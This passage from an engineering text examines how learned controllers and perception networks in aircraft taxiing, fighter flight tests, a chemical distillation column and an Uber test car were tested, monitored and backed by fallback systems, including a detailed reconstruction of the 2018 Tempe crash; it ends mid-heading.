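In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for that difficulty in a flight simulator. Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they had to find the weak points themselves. They simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds, with random weather, daylight hours and starting positions up to 8 metres from the line and 30 degrees off course. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in ten seconds and then stay there. It succeeded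 in 55.2 per cent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

The testers then repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, so the steering software was sound and the network had caused all the failures.

TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. Its results on clear afternoons were erratic, and at 2 p.m. it did better under dark clouds than in sunshine. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the camera's view shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared. TaxiNet did worst about 1,450 metres down the runway, where a crossing runway interrupted the painted markings and the aircraft veered off completely. Tyre marks on the runway made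 almost no difference.

NASA and Boeing researchers found the same sensitivity in a closely related system trained on images from 9 a.m. He, Yu and colleagues report in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* that the system's success rate stayed high until about 1 p.m. and fell sharply once the wing cast a shadow on the runway. When they simulated camera faults, wrong brightness or contrast settings could send the aircraft into the grass. A black square ten pixels wide, simulating dirt or an insect on the lens, had little effect in most positions but greatly reduced performance when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

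Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on the same number of images as before, but taken in more varied conditions. They chose the conditions at random for one version and spread them evenly over the possible range for another.

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

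The retrained versions met the requirement almost equally often, but one left the runway more than six times as often as the other. A developer who compared only the first column would have had little reason to prefer either. Retraining removed the dependence on time of day, though the evenly trained version still handled the crossing badly. Its 0.6 per cent departure rate amounts to leaving the runway once in about 83 minutes of simulated taxiing. The starting positions were harsher than in normal use, but this rate is still far too high for an aircraft.

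All of these faults were found on office computers. More simulation would probably find others, but only in conditions that someone had included in the simulator.

### The monitors around TaxiNet

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents the Collins design, which leaves the network unchanged and adds four monitors.

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
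|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity to estimate the distance from the centreline | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations to estimate the distance | If GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To allow recovery after the system has slowed or stopped the aircraft |

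The order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. If the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.05 metres per second, the position is wrong by 3 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 18 metres in the same time (½ × 0.01 × 60²). The computer-vision monitor can reset the GPS position whenever the line is clearly visible, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available.

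One program continually selects the monitor with the most reliable estimate. Another, the contingency manager, compares the aircraft's current position and predicted stopping position with safety limits, then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Because the fallback is to brake, no second steering system is necessary. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that they are correct.

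Slowing down is often better than stopping. It shortens the stopping distance, gives the network time to recover, for example once the aircraft has passed a crossing, and gives the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. To test the design, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

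A monitor can be much less accurate than a steering system, so GPS can be used to check the network even if it can't replace it. A position that may be wrong by 3 metres is useless for keeping an aircraft within 1.5 metres of a line, but it is good enough to establish that the aircraft is still well away from the runway's edge. But Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because other instruments measure the aircraft's position, whereas no simple instrument measures whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia.

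The Collins design follows ASTM F3269-17, a standard for limiting the behaviour of complex functions in unmanned aircraft. Cofer describes its goal as enough monitoring to let developers change the complex function without having the vehicle recertified, which would remove much of the cost of retraining. Developers would still need to run some tests, because a new network might trigger the monitors more often even if it could not cause an accident.

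### When the fallback must take over

This design follows the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, credits to Lui Sha's 2001 work. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that decides which controller to use. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the architecture to the problem of trying out new, complex controllers on systems where a mistake would be dangerous. The unproven controller has never had to be a neural network.

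The system must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep it safe. Switching at a safety limit is too late because the fallback needs time to act.

Suppose a taxiing aircraft can drift sideways at no more than 2 metres per second. The monitor needs 0.5 seconds to detect the drift, and the fallback needs another 2 seconds to end it. In those 2.5 seconds the aircraft can move 2 × 2.5 = 5 metres, so control must pass while at least 5 metres remain between the wheels and the runway's edge. The calculation is cautious because it assumes full drift until the last moment. Changing the assumptions changes the margin:

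| Situation | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 5 m |
| Position known only to within 1.5 m | 6.5 m |
| Detection takes 1.5 s | 7 m |
| Half the taxiing speed, at the same angle to the line | 2.5 m |

On a wide runway, the outer wheels might be 20 metres from the edge when the aircraft is on the centreline, so the aircraft could drift 15 metres before the monitor intervened. If a taxiway left only 6 metres to spare, the monitor would intervene after 1 metre of drift. Boeing's requirement allows 1.5 metres, so the monitor would interrupt a network that was working correctly. Slowing the aircraft would solve the problem, but taxiing would take longer.

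The guarantee holds whatever the network does, provided the three numbers are right. The drift limit must hold for any steering command the network could give, so engineers have to derive it from the steering mechanism and tyres rather than from the network's usual behaviour. A wet surface can lengthen the recovery time, and a busy computer can delay detection. A design with runtime assurance therefore needs these quantities measured on the real aircraft, even if engineers tested the network only in simulation.

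Whether an aircraft in flight can safely hand over control to its fallback depends on many variables at once. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts the existing methods into formulas worked out in advance, proofs computed during operation, and fixed safe regions. Each trades computing time against caution. A fixed region is quick to check but has to allow for a slippery runway even on a dry day. The paper concludes that the quality of the switching rule is limited by how well engineers know the region from which the fallback can recover.

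The hybrid version of ACAS Xu avoided this problem by fixing the handover points before the flight.

### How different monitors fail

The simplest monitors set limits on a network's outputs. If TaxiNet's estimate of the aircraft's sideways position jumps 3 metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, the estimate must be wrong, since no taxiing aircraft moves sideways at 30 metres per second. This check takes almost no computation, but it misses wrong answers that look reasonable, such as a steady estimate of 0.5 metres when the true value is 4 metres.

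Comparing the network's output with another sensor's can catch that error, as long as the other sensor does not fail for the same reason. The Collins computer-vision monitor uses conventional code, but it also needs visible markings, so a runway crossing could cause both it and TaxiNet to fail. Shadows and paint do not affect GPS. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes a similar case for combining different algorithms or sensors. It applies Simplex to perception itself and lets the learned and verified parts exchange information, whereas older versions of Simplex usually only switched between controllers.

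#### Detecting unfamiliar images

A third kind of monitor estimates whether an input resembles the training data. Many such detectors examine the activations, the numbers that the neurons produce on the way to an answer, and raise an alarm if the pattern differs too much from those recorded in training. The reason to expect this to work, according to Cofer in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, is that an input unlike the training data may produce novel activations, which may lead to dangerous outputs.

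But an unfamiliar input can also produce ordinary activations. Training favours information that reduces the network's errors on the training images, and the network may discard the rest. Suppose every training image shows a white centreline. Colour doesn't help locate the line, so the network's early layers may pass on only its position. Now the aircraft reaches a yellow line that curves off the runway towards a taxiway. Those layers produce the same output for a yellow line 3 metres to the left as for a white line in the same position. The later layers, and a detector that reads their activations, therefore can't distinguish the two lines. Whatever its alarm threshold, the detector reports a familiar image while the network follows the wrong line.

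A detector that works on the image itself could pick up the colour. One common type, the autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild training images, and flags an image as unfamiliar if it rebuilds it poorly. But it also reacts to changes that do not matter, such as the tyre marks that hardly affected TaxiNet. It can also miss small but important changes. A speck of dirt ten pixels wide covers 0.14 per cent of a 360-by-200-pixel image, so it would barely change the average error over the whole image.

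Collins rightly limited its confidence monitor to helping determine whether the aircraft may resume normal taxiing. The position monitors determine whether it must slow or stop. A position monitor could catch the yellow-line error even if nobody had foreseen it, because it measures where the aircraft is going, regardless of the cause.

#### Calibrated uncertainty

A monitor can also require a margin of error with each of the network's position estimates, and hand over control when the margin is too large. A network's raw confidence scores are often unreliable, so engineers calibrate them on images with known answers. In one method, conformal prediction, they run the network on, say, 1,000 images not used in training. If 95 per cent of its position errors are below 1.2 metres, they attach a margin of plus or minus 1.2 metres to each new estimate. About 95 per cent of the resulting ranges will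 contain the true position, provided that the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration images. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists airport images among the data used to evaluate monitors based on conformal prediction.

The 95 per cent is an average, so the ranges can be right much less often in some conditions. If nine in ten calibration images are from the morning, the ranges could be right for all of those but only half of the afternoon images (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95). An aircraft taxiing in the afternoon would then get a correct range only about half the time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work on error bounds that vary with the state of the system, which could reduce this problem where engineers know which conditions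 matter. It also recommends that a perception component report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold, so that software using its output does not treat a doubtful estimate as a fact.

### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A monitor that checks the network ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1 per cent of them raise a false alarm, there will be 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one during a five-minute taxi is 95 per cent.

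Such alarms are a safety problem because an aircraft that stops on an active runway is in the way of others. Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops among the system's safety requirements. In SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, the second network had a comparable drawback because it made the system miss more pedestrians.

Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the fallback takes over. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. But successive images are nearly the same, so a false alarm on one will often recur on the next. If half of all false alarms recur at the next check, the fallback would still take over wrongly about 4.5 times an hour. Waiting for two more checks also takes 0.2 seconds, which adds 0.4 metres to the margin needed in the taxiing example.

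Making the monitor less sensitive also reduces false alarms, but it misses more real failures. To measure the false alarm rate, engineers need long periods of ordinary operation with the real sensors. By the rule of three, 300 hours of taxiing without a false alarm would support a claim of at most one in 100 hours, which is a practical amount of testing. To measure missed failures, they need many examples of the network going wrong, which are easier to produce in a simulator, as Collins did with its badly trained networks.

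### A collision-avoidance network in flight

Boeing and Collins later used runtime assurance in flight, with a different network. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes how Boeing trained this network to steer around another aircraft and return to the original route. It learned by trial and error over about a million encounters in a simplified simulation. ACAS Xu gives a new turn advisory every second, but this system takes less than 60 milliseconds to produce a complete plan of 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart. A monitor can therefore check the whole manoeuvre before the aircraft begins it.

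In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the system avoided the conflict and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. In most of the failures, the aircraft had started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable whatever the fallback did, which is why the switching rule checks for conflicts early. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the network's failure rate was too high for it to work without a safety layer.

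Collins supplied that layer. According to Cofer, the monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and checks whether they will stay far enough apart. It does this for the network's plan and for one from a separate backup planner, then selects which to fly. Boeing demonstrated its system on a Cessna Caravan at an airport in Washington state in 2021. The Collins demonstrations covered encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell and a network the engineers had deliberately made defective.

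The test with the defective network is the most useful of these, because a test provides little evidence about the monitor if the monitor never has to act. A few planned encounters show that the switch can work on a real aircraft, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it would fail. The check also relies on assumptions about the other aircraft. If the intruder turns unexpectedly, a plan that passed may no longer be safe, and the monitor has to request another.

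Later formal analysis gave another reason for having the monitor. Cofer reports that the analysis confirmed some sensible behaviour, such as turning away from an aircraft flying dangerously close in the same direction. It also found situations in which the network did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum permitted distance.

### Learned pilots and automatic limits on the X-62A

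The best-known flights by learned controllers are those of the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a test aircraft. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes the aircraft's 2023 flights, in which machine-learning programs controlled it in simulated air combat. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode as a passenger in May 2024 while the aircraft pursued a piloted jet at more than 550 miles an hour.

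Newer flights have extended this to other tasks and aircraft. In 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso (2026), *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, reports that the aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits its users set. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with people supervising.

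These flights clearly show that learned controllers can fly a fighter through demanding manoeuvres, but they are weaker evidence of safety. Pilots remain aboard the X-62A to keep the tests safe, as InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) notes, so the last fallback is a person. The number of intercepts is also no measure of how often someone had to step in. Even with no interventions in the eight flights, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of needing one would be 31 per cent per flight.

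The same aircraft has tested an automatic safety layer, in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. A sudden switch can be disruptive, so the system shifts control gradually:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

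Here h measures how much safety margin remains, and β sets how late the system intervenes. To find h, the computer repeatedly simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's present state and takes the smallest margin to any limit along the way. Blending the commands in this way is a continuous form of the Simplex rule. With β = 1, the backup contributes 5 per cent of the command when h is 3, 37 per cent when h is 1, and all of it when h is 0.

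The system completed all 14 of its test points over five flights. A human pilot tried to fly through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between them. Because the method makes no assumption about the source of the commands, a determined pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a faulty network. The flights did not test what happens if a learned component supplies the wrong position or altitude.

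The flight tests also showed that the aircraft did not behave exactly as the model assumed. In the model, the g-force followed each command without overshooting, so capping the command at 4 g should have kept the force within that limit. In flight, the measured force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. Engineers could allow for this with a slightly lower cap. But the safety layer was the part of the system with a proof, and it still took a flight test to find out how closely the real aircraft matched the model used in that proof.

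In 2025 Boeing tested an automated taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, with pilots on board who mostly kept their hands off the controls (Boeing, 2025). Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, describes the system as based on machine learning and the trials as part of a project with EASA on what regulators should require. Boeing does not say whether the system is related to TaxiNet. The company intends pilots to monitor the system constantly, as they do an autopilot, and plans more laboratory and field tests before any trial on a jetliner.

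## A distillation column controlled by reinforcement learning

Chemical plants are a comparatively safe place to try a learned controller because they can usually stop if something goes wrong, and they had automatic shutdown systems long before anyone ran them with machine learning. In early 2022, a program supplied by Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, controlled part of a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days. The program had been trained by trial and error. The plant, then owned by the chemical company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene, a flammable gas used in synthetic rubber.

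The program ran a distillation column, a tower that separates substances by their boiling points. According to Yokogawa (2022), the two substances in this column boil at similar temperatures, and rain or snow could upset the process by suddenly cooling the air. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which saves steam.

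### What classical controllers let an engineer show in advance

The most common industrial controller is PID, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It measures the error e, the difference between the target and the actual level, and sets the valve from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change:

valve setting = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of e over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of e).

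An engineer with a simple model of the column can calculate which settings are stable before connecting the controller. Suppose the controller uses only the first term and corrects a fraction k of the error each minute. Each error is then (1 − k) times the previous one. With k = 0.5, an error of 10 shrinks to 5 and then 2.5. With k = 2.5, it becomes −15 and then 22.5, so the swings in the level keep growing. The loop is stable for any k between 0 and 2. If the level reading is a minute old, the upper limit falls to 1. An engineer who chooses k = 0.25 therefore knows that the loop will stay stable even with this delay, unless the real column responds at least four times as strongly as the model.

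Model predictive control uses the model during operation. Every minute or so, the program searches for the series of valve movements that has the lowest total cost over, say, the next hour and doesn't cross any set limit. It makes only the first movement, then measures the column and plans again.

Engineers can prove that this works if every plan has to end with the column on target, where staying adds no penalty. Suppose the best plan now has a penalty of 10 points, 3 of them from the first minute. A minute later, the rest of that plan is still available with a penalty of 7, so the new best plan has a penalty of 7 or less. The penalty keeps falling until the column reaches its target. The proof assumes that the model is accurate, although engineers can extend it to errors of limited size. Many industrial versions don't require plans to end on target and rely instead on a long planning period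 and tests on the plant.

The Yokkaichi plant already used PID and predictive control, but neither had worked for these two valves. Yokogawa says that PID works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and predictive control when the material vaporises rapidly or the raw material changes greatly. However, the companies compared the learned controller with manual operation, not with a newly designed predictive controller. The trial therefore shows that the learned controller automated a task that the existing controllers could not, but not that every classical design would have failed.

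### Training on a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, considers reward design the key to the method (quoted in Yokogawa (2023)). Suppose the program earns 1 point for each tonne of steam it saves and loses 2 points for each hour the level is outside its permitted range. If an hour outside the range saves 3 tonnes, the program gains 1 point overall and learns to let the level drift.

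The algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, is a kernel method, which judges an action by its similarity to cases already tried and does not need a deep neural network. The Yokkaichi trial is therefore evidence about learned controllers in general more than about deep learning. The validation problem is much the same as for deep learning, because the controller's behaviour comes from training and there appears to be no published stability margin for it like the factor of four above.

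Yokogawa built the simulator from the plant's design information. The algorithm needed only about 30 learning trials on it, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. A newer Yokogawa workflow in PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) uses deep learning to build the simulator too, from two years of plant records. These records contain little data on conditions that operators deliberately avoided, so the simulator may be least accurate where a faulty controller would do the most harm.

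The National Academies warn that reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers that nevertheless become unstable and cause crashes. Mistakes are harmless in the simulator but could damage a real column, so the companies gave the program control in stages.

| Stage | Who set the valves | What the stage could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The program | Differences between the simulator and the column |
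| Past plant data | Operators, in the past | What would have followed a different setting |
| Live advice, six months | Operators, who entered the settings they accepted | The effect of settings they rejected |
| Direct control, 35 days | The program, within fixed limits | Other seasons and rare faults |

*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by three Japanese ministries, reports that the second stage used a year of plant data. Past data are a weaker test for a controller than for a detector. If an operator closed a valve by 5 per cent and the level recovered, the records don't show whether the program's choice of 2 per cent would also have worked. Each setting also affects the next, as with ACAS Xu's advisories, so only direct control tests the whole loop on the real column.

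During the 35 days, operators could stop the program and return to normal control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The movements turned out to be harmless. But operators cannot easily tell whether an unfamiliar movement is safe or dangerous, so the ability to override the program is a weak safeguard on its own.

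### The reported results

The program ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Over the following year, it handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. ENEOS Materials then adopted it for regular use. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, said it had operated for more than four years without problems related to the model.

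Yokogawa's accounts differ on which version produced these results. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that the same model could remain in use after a maintenance shutdown in 2022. It later said that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If so, the results from the 35-day test and the year that followed came from two different controllers.

All the figures come from the companies. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage that includes Control Global's article, and there appears to be no independent measurement of the column's performance. The companies also do not say how often the column reached a safety limit, which would be the most useful figure for judging the risk.

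Yokogawa has since extended the method to larger processes. In 2025 several of its programs began controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers again trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Early results showed that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but a detailed evaluation was still under way (Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025)). In November 2026 Yokogawa made AI functions a standard part of its main plant control system, as it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

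### A shutdown system that ignores the controller

Sakura told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the settings the model could choose, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdown functions stayed active.

An independent shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves. For example, it may cut off the steam if the pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the controller is doing. An engineer can check that rule by reading it, and it remains valid however the controller was trained.

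The rule is deterministic, but the equipment that carries it out can fail. Suppose the steam valve sticks open once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. A stuck valve then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the valve is out of order 1/50 × 1/2 = 1/100 of the time.

Safety engineers call each occasion on which the shutdown system has to act a demand. If each demand has the same chance of finding the system out of order, then

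dangerous events per year = demands per year × probability that the shutdown fails.

| Demands per year | Shutdown fails | Dangerous events expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 100 | One in 100 years |
| 10 | 1 time in 100 | One in 10 years |
| 10 | 1 time in 1,000 | One in 100 years |

The fixed limit works for any controller, but the risk still depends on how often the controller reaches it. A learned controller that saves steam by running the column closer to the limit could make the plant ten times as dangerous, even with the same shutdown system.

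This division also makes the testing practical. By the rule of three, showing directly that a plant has at most one dangerous event in 100 years would take 300 years of operation without one. If engineers have already established that the shutdown fails at most once in 100 demands, they only need to show that there is at most one demand a year, which would take three years without a demand.

The 35-day test was much too short to establish a low rate of demands on the shutdown system. Even if no demands occurred during the test, the true rate could still be as high as 31 a year. Four years without a demand would lower that limit to 0.75 a year, which corresponds to about one dangerous event in 133 years with the same shutdown system. The need for such a long record is a strong reason to monitor a learned controller in use, and counting demands doesn't require understanding how the controller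 works.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation is valid only if the shutdown system is independent of whatever caused the demand. Suppose the controller and the shutdown system share a pressure sensor, and one demand in 20 occurs because that sensor reads too low. The shutdown system then fails on all of those demands and on 1 per cent of the others. With one demand a year, the rate of dangerous events is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06 a year, which is one every 17 years instead of one every 100.

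The plant must also have a known safe state that it can reach in time. For a distillation column, this usually means cutting off the heat and the feed. Even then, butadiene can slowly form solid polymer in pipes where it isn't flowing, so a stopped plant still needs attention.

Finally, engineers have to measure the demand rate in operation, including demands from other causes such as failed pumps, and measure it again whenever the controller is retrained.

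The simple multiplication is too pessimistic for some faults when demands are frequent. A stuck valve stays stuck until someone notices, and each successful shutdown shows that the valve still works. If sticking were the only fault, ten demands a year would cause about one dangerous event in 56 years, because the valve sticks only once in 50 years and the annual test finds about a tenth of those cases before a demand occurs. The multiplication is accurate for faults that can arise separately at each demand, such as a pressure rise too fast for the valve. The industrial standard IEC 61508 uses a failure probability per demand only for systems that face at most one demand a year, and dangerous failures per hour for systems that face more.

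### Systems that cannot simply stop

An aircraft in flight can't be shut down the way a column can by cutting off the steam. Its backup controller has to fly and land it, so the controller must keep working long after it takes over. If the controller fails on average once in 10,000 hours and has to fly for another two hours, it will fail before landing in about one takeover in 5,000, even if it always starts correctly. Having to handle weather, traffic and landing also makes it far harder to verify than a rule that closes a valve.

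A nuclear reactor lies between the two. Its shutdown system can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power and about half a per cent a day later. For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, that is roughly 200 megawatts and then 15. The reactor is safe only if something keeps removing that heat, so engineers must include failures of the cooling system in the calculation.

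### Standards and nuclear regulators

Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the same three ministries, distinguish the learned component from the protections that check or correct its output and from independent protections such as automatic shutdowns. The guidelines set four levels of risk avoidance, which determine how thoroughly developers must check the data, the model and its operation. Their revision links this assessment to traditional hazard analysis (FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*). Two leaders of the Yokkaichi project, one from each company, sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines, so the project's use of them is not an independent check.

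The ministries' published example describes an earlier plan for Yokkaichi, in which operators would make the final decision. It requires the program's output to stay within the equipment's permitted range. In another example, from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the program sends settings directly to the plant. Because no operator reviews each setting, this example also requires a warning when conditions lie outside those the program learned from.

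The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives guidance on AI in functional safety, the field that IEC 61508 covers, but sets no binding requirements. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects one from outside. The Yokkaichi controller is of the second kind, since the shutdown system works without it, but it can still affect safety by changing how often that system has to act. Putting a learned component inside the shutdown system would be a much larger step, because engineers could no longer check the shutdown limit by reading a rule.

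*GURU* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a 2024 assessment, expects nuclear plants to use physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. The commission's concerns about AI include distribution shift, opacity, rare inputs and the lack of an independent source of correct answers to test against. The company behind *GURU* is developing reactor software that gives physics-based models the final authority, so it has an interest in this reading. *GURU* also notes that a rule the commission proposed in 2026 for very small reactors anticipates autonomous operation. This does not mean the commission approves of learned controllers, because conventional automation can also run a reactor autonomously.

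## Automated driving: learned perception and planning combined with fixed rules

A shutdown system in a chemical plant can rely on a pressure gauge, but a braking rule in an automated car depends on information about what is on the road, and much of that information comes from trained networks. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car that combined learned and rule-based software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk.

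The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
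| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; system suppresses braking for one second |
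| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds, gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Employee takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. Radar detected her when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, did so less than half a second later. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict a collision until she was in front of the car.

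### How the fixed rules made the errors worse

A person pushing a bicycle is easy to misclassify. The error mattered so much because of the rules Uber's engineers had written for using the classification. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and treated the object as new, with no known movement. It predicted that an "other" object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

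The positions and lane widths in the NTSB report show that a straight line through Herzberg's past positions, which the software discarded, would have predicted her path better than any of the software's own predictions, regardless of how it classified her. She walked roughly 10 feet between the first detection and the moment she entered the lane next to the car's, 3.9 seconds before impact, at a speed of about 1.8 metres per second. At that speed, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane and reach the car's lane in about another 2.3 seconds, which is almost exactly what happened. When she entered the adjacent lane, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 50 metres with moderate braking of 4 metres per second squared.

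Under separate rules for emergencies, if avoiding a collision needed very hard or sudden braking, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the employee to act. It gave no alert during that second. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the system sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

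Besides delaying braking by one second, the rules limited how quickly it could build up. Deceleration could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared took up to 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact under this limit would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase from 5 to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

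The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the British organisation Thatcham Research also tested a real car with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the factory system avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

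### The employee and the company

The employee was streaming a television show on a phone and spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. It also found that people are very poor at watching for automation failures when these are rare, and get worse the rarer they are. Uber had made this problem worse about five months earlier by removing the second employee from each car. Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the driver-facing camera, and the company had no safety division or overall safety plan.

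More test driving would not have fixed these faults. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told investigators that they encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Engineers could have tested such a crossing in simulation or on a closed track. In 2018, the NTSB told the government that manufacturers cannot prove a new technology safe by testing it on public roads, and that developers need to define safety before such tests begin.

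After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep each object's history when its classification changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay and left Volvo's emergency braking system on. To leave that system on, Uber had to change its radar frequencies and decide when each system's braking command took priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at the original speed of 45 mph.

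### A minimum following distance

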